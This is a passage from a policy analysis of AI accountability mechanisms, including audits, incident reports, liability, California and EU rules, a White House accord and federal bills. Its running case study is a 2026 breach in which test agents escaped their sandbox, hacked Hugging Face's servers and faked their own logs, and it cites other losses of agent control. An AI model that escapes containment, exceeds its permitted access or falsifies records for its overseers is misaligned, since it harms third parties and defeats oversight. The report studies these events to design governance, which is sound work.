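The table's "strong" rating for liability is accurate for harms such as a wrong dose of medicine, but not for a pandemic whose damages exceed any developer's assets. Incident reports rate poorly on both proof and consequence, but they may be the most cost-effective mechanism in the table because a short report costs little and can start an investigation.

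### The July breach, mechanism by mechanism

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows how long there was to intervene. Agents began leaving messages for one another on an internal server on May 12, and one reached the internet on May 26. A team at OpenAI noticed both in late May. But the leaders who handled an outage on that server in early July did not know about the messages, so they repaired the server and the tests resumed. By July 11, more than six weeks after the first internet access, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's machines. OpenAI's own alert came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face told the public.

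OpenAI said in July that its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR's count of about 700 attacking agents replaced an earlier assumption of one or two.

The legal consequences came later. A public interest law group sued OpenAI on September 29 (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). California's attorney general opened an investigation in September and had served OpenAI with a subpoena by early October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*).

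On November 16, California also sued OpenAI, under its general law against unfair and unlawful business practices. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had told the attorney general's office of more than 80 losses of control over its agents during testing, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). The European Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

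| Mechanism | What it made known or changed | What it could have done if fully in force |
|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | Hugging Face revealed the attack, and OpenAI identified the models | A duty to publish escapes from test environments could have exposed the May activity |
| Ethical practice | OpenAI quarantined the research model, delayed training and tightened its safeguards | A rule to stop tests after unexplained internet access could have ended them in May |
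| Boards and employee reports | A board committee oversaw the review | Directors who heard the staff's warnings about monitoring could have ordered a halt |
| Incident reports | OpenAI told the EU's AI Office | An early confidential report could have let officials warn other developers |
| Independent audits | METR and Redwood Research, though not formal auditors, established the scale and found faked logs | An audit of the test environment could have found the server's route to the internet |
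| Public oversight bodies | California issued a subpoena, and the AI Office sent questions | Inspectors could have examined the sandbox or suspended the tests |
| Liability | California's suit made public the alleged 80 losses of control | Fear of damages could have led OpenAI to isolate its tests better |

The right-hand column is generous because it is based on the assumption that people would have understood what they were told. Some OpenAI staff had the key facts in May, but the tests continued.

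### Binding promises may become vaguer

Companies can make their promises harder to enforce under American securities law by keeping them vague. Courts dismiss general corporate statements as "puffery", meaning that no reasonable investor would rely on them. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court rejected a suit by investors in a health insurer because the company's statements about integrity and compliance were too general. A specific promise, such as monthly checks, would have been easier to enforce.

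However, voluntary promises have weakened too, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* points out that no external standard prevented this. Frameworks are therefore unlikely to stay precise just because they are unenforceable.

It would be better for the law to set a minimum level of detail. For each danger, it could require a framework to name the test, the result that counts as alarming and the response. Ziosi lists the required level of detail among the choices California faces in implementing SB 53.

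Auditors could also judge the framework itself. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would apply this approach to the largest companies, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Licensed auditors would judge whether a "very large" developer's safety practices are adequate, while audits of a "large" developer would check only whether it follows its framework. A vague framework would then give the largest developers less protection from criticism, but auditors would need a standard for what counts as adequate.

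### Candour can become evidence

If California's account is right, OpenAI gave investigators a damaging figure that later appeared in a lawsuit, and other developers' lawyers will have noticed. In *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (2009), Rogers and Van Buskirk studied 827 American class actions over companies' disclosures and found that the companies gave investors less information after the suits.

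Experience in medicine is more encouraging. The University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 a month per 100,000 patient encounters. The study had no control group, so other changes may explain part of the fall. A hospital also knows whom it has hurt and can make that person an offer, whereas a developer that admits to a near miss has nobody to settle with and may only be helping future opponents.

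American law bars claimants from using the National Transportation Safety Board's aviation accident reports as evidence in damages suits, but they can still prove the underlying facts in other ways. A legislature could adopt the same compromise for AI, keeping incident reports out of private suits without granting immunity for the incidents. Claimants would lose a convenient source of evidence, but companies might not write frank reports without this protection.

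A company that withholds information can also face legal action if an authority can compel answers. California's complaint accuses OpenAI of thwarting the investigation and answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", Smalley reports.

### Public detail may help attackers

A report that explains how an agent escaped could teach other people, or other agents, to do the same. Research on software flaws offers evidence both for and against disclosure. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora and colleagues, 2010) found that public disclosure made a vendor about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. But Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) found that attacks spiked when a patch revealed a flaw that had been secret.

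Security researchers usually handle this by telling the vendor first and publishing after a delay. OpenAI's agents had exploited server software made by JFrog, and OpenAI told JFrog about one flaw weeks before publishing its report. This approach works less well for a model's safeguards, because developers often can't repair them completely. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) describes strings of text that made openly available models comply with harmful requests, some of which also worked on commercial chatbots. A working string like this should go to the affected developers and not into a public report.

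Officials need a secure way to exchange such details. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes using a platform that financial regulators already have. But too much secrecy can prevent useful outside scrutiny. Arnold and Llerena point out that outside experts, including employees of OpenAI's competitors, asked many of the most useful questions about the July breach because they could discuss it in public. It seems sensible to publish what happened and how the developer responded, and to withhold only the instructions that would let someone repeat the incident.

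### The firms that test most have most to report

Suppose developer A's agents escape their restrictions 100 times a year and A notices 90 of the escapes, while developer B's agents escape 300 times and B notices only 30. If both developers report every escape they notice, A will look three times as dangerous as B, even though B's agents escape three times as often.

Hospitals that scan patients for blood clots more often tend to find more of them. *Evaluation of Surveillance Bias and the Validity of the Venous Thromboembolism Quality Measure* (Bilimoria and colleagues, 2013) compared about 2,800 American hospitals. The quarter that scanned least often found 5 clots per 1,000 discharges, while the quarter that scanned most often found 13.5. A patient choosing a hospital by its clot rate might well avoid those that check most carefully.

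One remedy is for each company to report what share of its runs it monitors. If company A monitors 90% of its runs and company B monitors 10%, a reader can divide each company's reported escapes by its share to estimate the true total, provided the monitored runs are typical. The Institute for Law & AI wants to amend SB 53 to require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, which would make it harder for them to avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. The amendment would also define reportable incidents by observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls.

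The law can also reward testing directly. A Texas AI law in force since January 2026 gives a company a defence if it finds its own violation through adversarial testing.

California's suit against OpenAI is an imperfect example of punishing a company for diligent testing, because the state objects to the security around the tests. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the attorney general called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the suit "appears to single out OpenAI", and a company that had run fewer tests might have had fewer incidents to admit. Still, a law can encourage testing and also penalise a company for testing a dangerous model in a poorly secured sandbox.

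### Safe harbours and weak audits

A safe harbour protects a company from a legal consequence if it has met a set condition, such as passing an audit. Since 2018, Ohio has offered a defence against some lawsuits over stolen data to businesses that reasonably follow a recognised cybersecurity framework. Safe harbours give companies a reason to adopt a standard that no law requires.

But when a safe harbour depends on a clean audit, its value depends on how reliably the auditor catches breaches. Suppose a company in breach of its duties would otherwise owe $100 million in damages, and a clean audit blocks the claim completely. The company then pays only if the auditor catches the breach. If the auditor catches 80% of breaches, the expected payment is $80 million. If the auditor catches 12%, roughly the rate implied by Gujarat's old system, the expected payment is $12 million, and the victims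 of the other 88% of breaches get nothing.

The PIP breast implant scandal shows that the worry is realistic. PIP, a French company, filled implants with industrial silicone while the German certification body TÜV Rheinland certified its quality system. TÜV Rheinland had examined PIP's procedures and paperwork rather than the implants. If the certificate had been a complete defence, it would have protected PIP against claims by the women who received them.

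As first drafted in 2025, California's SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence in suits over injury or property damage. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments in July 2026 instead reduced the audit to one piece of evidence, which it remained in the final law. The defendant can cite the audit, and the claimant can ask what the auditor checked and who paid. This gives companies less certainty than a defence would, but that is reasonable while auditing standards are so immature.

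Herbosch discusses a different safe harbour, for companies that report incidents. As in aviation, a regulator would waive sanctions for what a company reported, or at least treat the company as acting in good faith. The waiver would bind only the regulator, so victims could keep their claims. It would need an exception for reckless conduct.

### What each mechanism needs from the others

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each proposed a federal framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's framework for presenting duties as a list when they are a sequence with "unstated prerequisites". The same criticism applies to many proposals that simply add one mechanism to another.

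Audits need stated criteria, most of which companies have so far written for themselves. Courts also need criteria in negligence cases, where a judge could compare the developer's conduct with published standards and earlier audits.

Regulators need information to investigate. California's investigation began after Hugging Face, OpenAI and METR had published their accounts, and the attorney general then subpoenaed more information. If Hugging Face had not noticed the intrusion or had kept quiet, officials might not have known what to ask. The Institute for Law & AI proposes making such investigations easier by letting the Office of Emergency Services compel records and testimony, and by requiring developers to preserve evidence of an incident for five years.

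To be effective, disclosure must reach someone with the power to act on it. Arnold and Llerena warn that if reports sit in a state agency with limited authority, society bears the cost of reporting without most of the benefit. The American Enterprise Institute calls mandatory transparency the right starting point. That is plausible because every other mechanism can use the information, but a legislature that requires only transparency may get little from it.

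### Estimates of what compliance costs

Most published estimates of compliance costs concern earlier drafts of legislation or other kinds of AI. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements for a high-risk system worth about €170,000 would cost €6,000 to €7,000, and that verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. The total is 5% to 9% of the system's value. The estimate covers systems such as hiring tools and predates the Act's duties for general-purpose models.

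The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank often critical of technology regulation, published much higher estimates that year. It estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years, and a small firm with a high-risk system up to €400,000. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's supporting study replied that the think tank had misused their figures. They argued that it had applied a worst-case overhead too widely, since most AI would not be high-risk and many firms already did some of the required work.

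The policy analyst Will Rinehart (2025) used several language models to estimate the work needed to comply with an early version of New York's RAISE Act, a frontier AI law. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year. At an assumed $200 an hour, that is about $214,000 to $562,000, or at most 0.11% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. Language models' guesses are weak evidence, and the hours don't include an Illinois audit.

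Officials' cost forecasts can also be far too low. When American regulators required public companies to report on their financial controls after the Enron scandal, they predicted an average cost of about $91,000 a year. A survey of 217 companies in 2005 put the first-year cost at $4.4 million. The comparison exaggerates the error, because the companies surveyed were large and the official figure left out auditors' fees, but the gap is still a good reason to distrust precise cost forecasts for AI audits.

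For a large training run, the computing power for monitoring like OpenAI's would probably cost far more than preparing the reports.

### Small developers and open weights

Many compliance costs are fixed, so they take a larger share of small firms' revenue. A $500,000 bill is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, but 10% for one that takes in $5 million. The US Government Accountability Office found this pattern in financial audits in 2006. The smallest public companies paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, while the largest paid 13 cents.

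The revenue threshold in the American state laws spares small developers most of this burden. The laws also limit duplicate work. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that developers may meet some state duties by complying with qualifying federal standards that are substantially equivalent. TechNet, an industry group, objects that separate state auditing schemes could impose conflicting best practices, which would be harder for a small company with one lawyer and customers in many states to handle than for OpenAI.

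Thresholds can cover too many models or too few. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad definition burdens relatively benign models. The Institute for Law & AI worries that a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations will miss dangerous models as better methods reduce the computation needed to train them. It would require frontier developers to report on all their foundation models, which would cover efficient models at those companies without extending the duty to small firms.

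Regulating uses instead of models does not necessarily help small companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that rules on uses can be just as onerous as rules on models. A start-up that builds a medical assistant on someone else's model might fall outside every law on frontier models and still have to satisfy health, privacy and consumer regulators.

Publishers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, can test a model before release, but they can't monitor private copies, update their safeguards or recall them. They therefore couldn't fully meet a duty to detect incidents after release. Legislators have sometimes recognised this problem. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but an amendment limited this requirement to copies the developer controlled.

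The AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from preparing technical documentation for authorities and for companies that build on the model, unless the model has systemic risk. These providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. Most small firms that fine-tune a model therefore avoid the provider's duties.

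None of the cost estimates above separates open-weight publishers from other developers. The costs could be high relative to these publishers' income, because many give their models away and can't pass the costs on to customers. But open weights also make some checks easier, because an auditor can test the exact version people are using, and repeat the test years later, without the developer's permission.

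## How existing and proposed regimes combine the mechanisms

California, the EU, the White House and the sponsors of three bills in Congress have each combined several accountability mechanisms, but each combination depends on one mechanism more than on the others.

| Combination | What carries most of the weight | What happens if that fails |
|---|---|---|
| California's "trust but verify" | The developer's own safety framework, which it must publish and follow | The attorney general can sue, if somebody notices |
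| The EU's AI Act and code of practice | Legal duties, which a company can meet by following the code | The AI Office can demand evidence, impose a fine or remove the model from the market |
| The White House accord | Controls inside the company, with an outside auditor and a board committee | Bad publicity or pressure from the White House |
| The federal bills | Tests by government staff or independent organisations | The government could block the model |

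### Trust but verify in California

The expert panel that advised California's governor in 2025 called its approach "trust but verify", and SB 53 follows it. In the Carnegie Endowment's report *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues present the approach as an answer to a dilemma about evidence. AI changes so fast that legislators who act early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious dangers. California therefore trusts developers, who have much of the expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them. Officials check the companies' claims, and legislators can use what they learn to write better laws.

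So far California has trusted AI developers more than it has checked their claims, because its Office of Emergency Services has no power to test models. The state could sue OpenAI over the July breach only because California had an older law on business practices and outsiders had published what they knew.

Singer and colleagues accept that California should go further than SB 53. The state still has to build its capacity to evaluate models, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. Its new rules for auditors help with the first task, but they don't require any developer to hire an auditor. Still, SB 53 was probably close to the most that California could have enacted a year after the governor vetoed SB 1047, and Illinois has since added a compulsory audit to the same design.

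### A law with a code attached

The AI Act states the duties of model providers in broad terms. Article 55, for example, requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" but does not specify which tests to run. Independent experts drafted a code of practice to fill in such details, and the European Commission published it in July 2025.

The code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models. Its third and much longer chapter, on safety and security, applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to write a safety framework and to assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves out the last of these, since it does not track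 persuasion. Signatories also agree to have independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they search for qualified evaluators and find none. They give the AI Office unredacted copies of their framework and of a report on each model, which neither California nor Illinois requires.

More than 20 companies had signed the code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

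Signing the code changes how a company proves that it has met its duties under the Act, but not the duties themselves, which bind everyone who sells a general-purpose model in the EU. A signatory can point to the code, and the Commission concentrates on whether the company follows it. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. However, it can still find that a signatory broke the Act.

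A company that hasn't signed the code must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance. The Commission's guidelines suggest that it compare its own measures with those in the code and explain any gaps. They also say that it may receive more requests for information, since officials initially know less about what it does. Meta could therefore test its models' hacking ability in a different way from the code, but it would have to persuade the AI Office that its tests were good enough. xAI would have to justify its own measures for transparency and copyright but could rely on the code for safety.

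This arrangement works better than California's when a company abandons a commitment. A developer that leaves the code must still comply with the Act, whereas a Californian developer that drops a promise from its framework may no longer be bound by it. But the code shares some of the weakness of California's approach, because signatories set their own levels of acceptable risk. Signing the code also doesn't close the Act's gap for internal models.

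### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI in general. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon were not among them. The accord has four layers, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

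1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. The controls should also keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

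The accord gave no dates. In early December the companies agreed on some with the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
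| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Companies face no penalty for missing a deadline, and the auditors have no date by which to finish. The controls are meant to monitor how models behave in "critical areas", but Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that nobody has defined these. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still decide how far their own oversight extends. Companies must also hire their auditors a month before they need to have any standards for the auditors to apply, so an auditor that helps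 write the standards during that month will then be checking its own work.

The accord's reports go to the company's own board committee. The board could stop a release in response, but under the accord it would answer to nobody if it ignored them. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

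Still, the accord has two advantages. The companies are due to have auditors three months after signing, while the Illinois audits can't begin until 2028. Its controls also apply during training, so they cover internal models that the EU's rules may miss.

The task force has also asked for more than the accord contains. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that its first action came after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. The task force then told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). A company may hesitate to ignore this because the government took Anthropic's best models off the market in June. But this pressure depends on what officials want in a given week, and outsiders can't easily tell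 what officials have asked for or whether a company complied.

### Three bills in Congress

The three main federal bills on frontier AI would give the government much more power than the accord does. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July. Senator Adam Schiff, also a Democrat, has introduced the MONITOR Act. Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a draft soon afterwards.

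Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) find in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ mainly in who tests the models and when the government can step in.

| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department | New body in the Commerce Department |
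| Tester | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Control over release | The government can block a dangerous model | The developer needs approval before release | The Commerce Secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Much would therefore depend on the judgement of the verification organisations, and the government would have to use its power to block a model to make up for their mistakes.

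The MONITOR Act would set up a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, though on paper the administration's policy is voluntary. Its June executive order lets companies give security agencies early access to their models but gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). A licensing law would at least specify what a developer has to show. In September, Schiff praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026), but the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators there.

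Under the SAFE AI Act, models would have to meet government standards. Government evaluators would test them before internal as well as external deployment, so a developer couldn't avoid testing by using a model only internally. These evaluators also wouldn't depend on the developer for next year's fee. The pollution auditors in Gujarat did depend on the companies they audited, and this was their main weakness. But the government would need many more evaluators. If the existing federal testing centre spent its whole $10 million budget on evaluators at $250,000 a year each, it could employ 40, or eight for each of five developers.

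The bill would let the testing centre impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that officials could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each said they would accept a pause only if others stopped too, a condition that voluntary frameworks couldn't meet. A federal limit would meet it only in part, because it would apply to all American developers at once but not to Chinese ones.

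The SAFE AI Act also goes furthest on liability. It would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A company in Hugging Face's position could then probably recover its losses without a long argument about what a reasonable developer would have done. Hashim and colleagues mention no comparable liability regime in the other two bills.

The main drawback of the SAFE AI Act is that most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, they would start in September 2028. The Commerce Secretary would, however, get the power to issue emergency orders almost immediately.

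Anthropic has offered lawmakers a much narrower draft. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft takes these figures from California, where they help define the risks a developer must assess, and uses them to limit when the government may act. A model like the prototype in the July breach might well fall below that threshold until it was too late. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could even make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. That seems right, given that the June export controls had no such threshold. Developers have a fair interest in knowing what would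 justify an order against them, but a lower threshold could serve that interest just as well.

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that this Congress doesn't pass will lapse when it ends in early January. Democrats will then take control, which should help the bills' sponsors. But Trump would still have to sign any bill, and on the day of the accord he promised not to support "guardrails" on AI.

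### Floors and ceilings

A federal law can override state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. It can set maximum requirements that states may not exceed, or minimum requirements that they may add to. An accord or an executive order can't do either by itself, so the laws in California, New York and Illinois stand unless Congress preempts them or a court strikes them down.

For most of 2026, the leading federal proposals would have limited how strictly states could regulate AI. In June, Obernolte and Trahan proposed preempting state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The first version of their FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on transparency about frontier risks, audits or incident reports, MLex reports. The White House's legislative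 framework combined preemption with a promise to create no new regulator (AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). By December, none of the three main bills would preempt stronger state laws. Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)), and Maloy wants Utah to be able to set its own safeguards.

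The case for a ceiling is that developers sell the same model everywhere, so 50 sets of rules would mean extra work for little extra safety. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists avoiding such a patchwork among the purposes of the original FRONTIER Act. The argument is reasonable if the federal law replaces each state duty with one at least as strong. But Congress might pass a weak law, or a later administration might stop enforcing it, and no state could fill the gap. The federal testing centre's recent troubles suggest that this risk isn't remote. Preemption that expires, as in the June draft, would limit the damage because Congress would have to revisit the subject.

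### From persuasion to sanctions

The usual argument for combining mechanisms comes from Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They picture enforcement as a pyramid. The regulator starts at the base with persuasion, where most cases should end. If a company doesn't cooperate, the regulator moves up to a warning, then to civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspending a licence and finally revoking it. If the company starts cooperating, the regulator moves back down.

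Each level depends on those above it. Companies listen to advice because they know the regulator can take harsher measures, though it rarely has to. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that punishing everyone from the start would be expensive and would make well-meaning companies resentful, while relying only on persuasion would let dishonest ones take advantage.

The EU comes closest to a full pyramid. The AI Office can move from informal talks to compulsory requests, fines and the removal of a model. California has the lower levels, but the strongest sanction in SB 53 is a penalty too small to matter much to a large developer. The federal government currently has only the lowest and highest levels. It can ask companies to honour the accord, or it can stop a model through export controls, as it did in June. If a company missed the deadline for hiring an auditor, an official would have to choose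 between a letter of complaint and something close to a ban. Companies know that a near-ban is unlikely for so small an offence, so the threat gives them little extra reason to comply. The bills would add some of the missing levels. The SAFE AI Act, for instance, includes civil penalties.

Ayres and Braithwaite also describe a model very like SB 53, called enforced self-regulation, in which each company writes its own rules and breaking them is an offence. In their model, however, the regulator must first approve the rules. SB 53 doesn't require this approval, so California can punish a developer for breaking its framework but not for writing a poor one.

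The pyramid works only if the regulator can detect breaches and the developer expects to deal with the regulator for a long time. Suppose a developer saves $100 million by skipping some tests. If the regulator finds out, it imposes strict inspections that cost the developer $40 million a year for five years, or $200 million. Skipping the tests then pays only if the chance of discovery is below 50%. But a developer that cares only about the next two years, perhaps because it expects the race to be over by then, counts just $80 million of that cost, so it would skip the tests even if it were certain to be caught.

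Gradual escalation is also poorly suited to catastrophic risks. Robert Baldwin and Julia Black argue in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) that a regulator may have to go straight to the higher levels when a disaster is possible. A warning letter is a sensible response to a late transparency report, but not to a model that is copying itself onto other companies' servers. The emergency powers in the SAFE AI Act and the AI Office's interim measures let officials skip levels, so the objection counts more against a rigid pyramid than against having several levels.

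### Layers that fail together

People also defend layering because one mechanism may catch what another misses. This helps less when the layers make the same mistakes. If each of the accord's four layers independently caught 70% of serious problems, all four would miss only 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. But if a fifth of the problems left no trace in the company's logs, and all four layers relied on those logs, they would miss that fifth and 0.8% of the rest, or about 20.6% of all problems. Another layer that relied on the same logs would hardly change the result.

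OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own logs, so the company's control team, internal checkers, auditor and board could all have read the same false record and agreed with one another. A mechanism that draws on a different source of information is more useful than another check of the same one. Hugging Face noticed the July intrusion because it was monitoring its own systems. An employee who knows which runs nobody monitored, or an evaluator who can test the model directly, would also add new information. By this measure, the EU's combination is stronger than the accord because the AI Office can gather evidence itself, although it hasn't yet announced that it has compelled any developer to give it access.

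### What layering costs

A developer covered by every regime may have to report the same event to California, New York, two offices in Illinois, the EU's AI Office and a federal task force. The repeated paperwork costs little compared with a training run, and one document can sometimes serve two regimes, as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework does in California and the EU. Time is a bigger problem, because in the first 72 hours after a serious incident, the few engineers who understand it should be containing it rather than answering several sets of questions. A shared reporting form would remove most of this burden while preserving each agency's right to the information.

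State rules so far mostly differ without conflicting, though critics also warn of conflicts. The three states define a critical safety incident in the same words, and a developer that meets New York's 72-hour deadline will usually have met California's 15-day deadline too. This may change as more states act. Virginia and Connecticut already have working groups and pilot programmes on auditing or independent verification, and Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". If ten states each defined a qualified auditor differently, it would be a nuisance and would strengthen the case for a federal standard, at least on that point.

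Large firms can spread the cost of these mechanisms over more revenue, and the accord may give them a further advantage. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and they envisage that some of the accord's measures may later become law. Six of the richest companies in the industry could end up writing rules that their smaller competitors have to follow. These companies know the most about the subject and should be involved, but smaller developers and independent researchers should also have a say before any such standard becomes binding.

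The objection about delay is harder to answer. In June 2025, 18 months before December 2026, no American state had enacted a frontier AI law and OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5. Rules that start 18 months after a law passes may therefore apply to models very different from those legislators had in mind. The usual reason for delay is that an agency needs time to hire people and write standards. That applies to government testing but not to incident reports, which the largest developers already have to prepare for California. Congress could require these reports at once. Otherwise, the Commerce Secretary might have the power to stop a dangerous model in an emergency but no reliable way to learn about the emergency.

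### An order for a government with few specialists

Most governments can't build everything at once. Suppose that one has ten people who understand frontier models, and that a thorough test of a model occupies five of them for two months. The ten could test 12 models a year and would have no time for anything else. A government in that position might build the parts in this order:

1. Compulsory incident reports, a duty to preserve records, and protection for employees who come forward.
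2. Powers to demand documents and to halt a model for a short time, with written reasons and a quick appeal to a court.
3. A minimum level of detail for safety frameworks.
4. Audits paid for from a common fund, with the government's specialists rechecking a sample.
5. Government testing of the most dangerous models, and possibly licensing.

The early steps require lawyers and administrators more than machine-learning experts. They also produce the evidence the later steps require, since officials who have read a year of incident reports will know better what a framework should cover. The second step comes before audits because a bad audit report matters little unless someone can act on it, as Gujarat's regulator could by closing a plant.

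*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a different order, with standards first, then independent examiners, then consequences. Several American agencies and national laboratories would define levels of danger and the safeguards for each within six months. It argues that without these standards "nothing else works", because examiners would have nothing to enforce. This is a serious objection to putting standards third. The June export controls showed the risk of giving officials the power to stop a model without a published test for when to use it. However, few countries have laboratories that could write such standards in six months, and companies can report incidents, such as an agent breaking out of a sandbox, before anyone has agreed how dangerous they are. A reasonable compromise would be to publish a short, rough test when officials are given the power to halt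 a model, and to refine it as reports come in.

Starting with the easy steps is also politically risky, because legislators who have passed a reporting law may feel that they have dealt with AI and move on. Hashim similarly fears that Anthropic's draft could forestall stronger regulation. A government could guard against this by putting the later steps into the same law with fixed starting dates, as Illinois did with its audits. But it would then have to choose the dates before it knows how fast the technology will move or whether there will be enough auditors.

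Someone who expects a catastrophe within two or three years would reject the sequence as too slow and put all ten specialists on testing immediately. They would be right if the danger were that close, since incident reports are of little use when the first serious incident may be the catastrophe itself. A government that isn't sure could divide its staff, and could save some of their time by asking developers for the unredacted frameworks and model reports that signatories of the European code already give to the AI Office.
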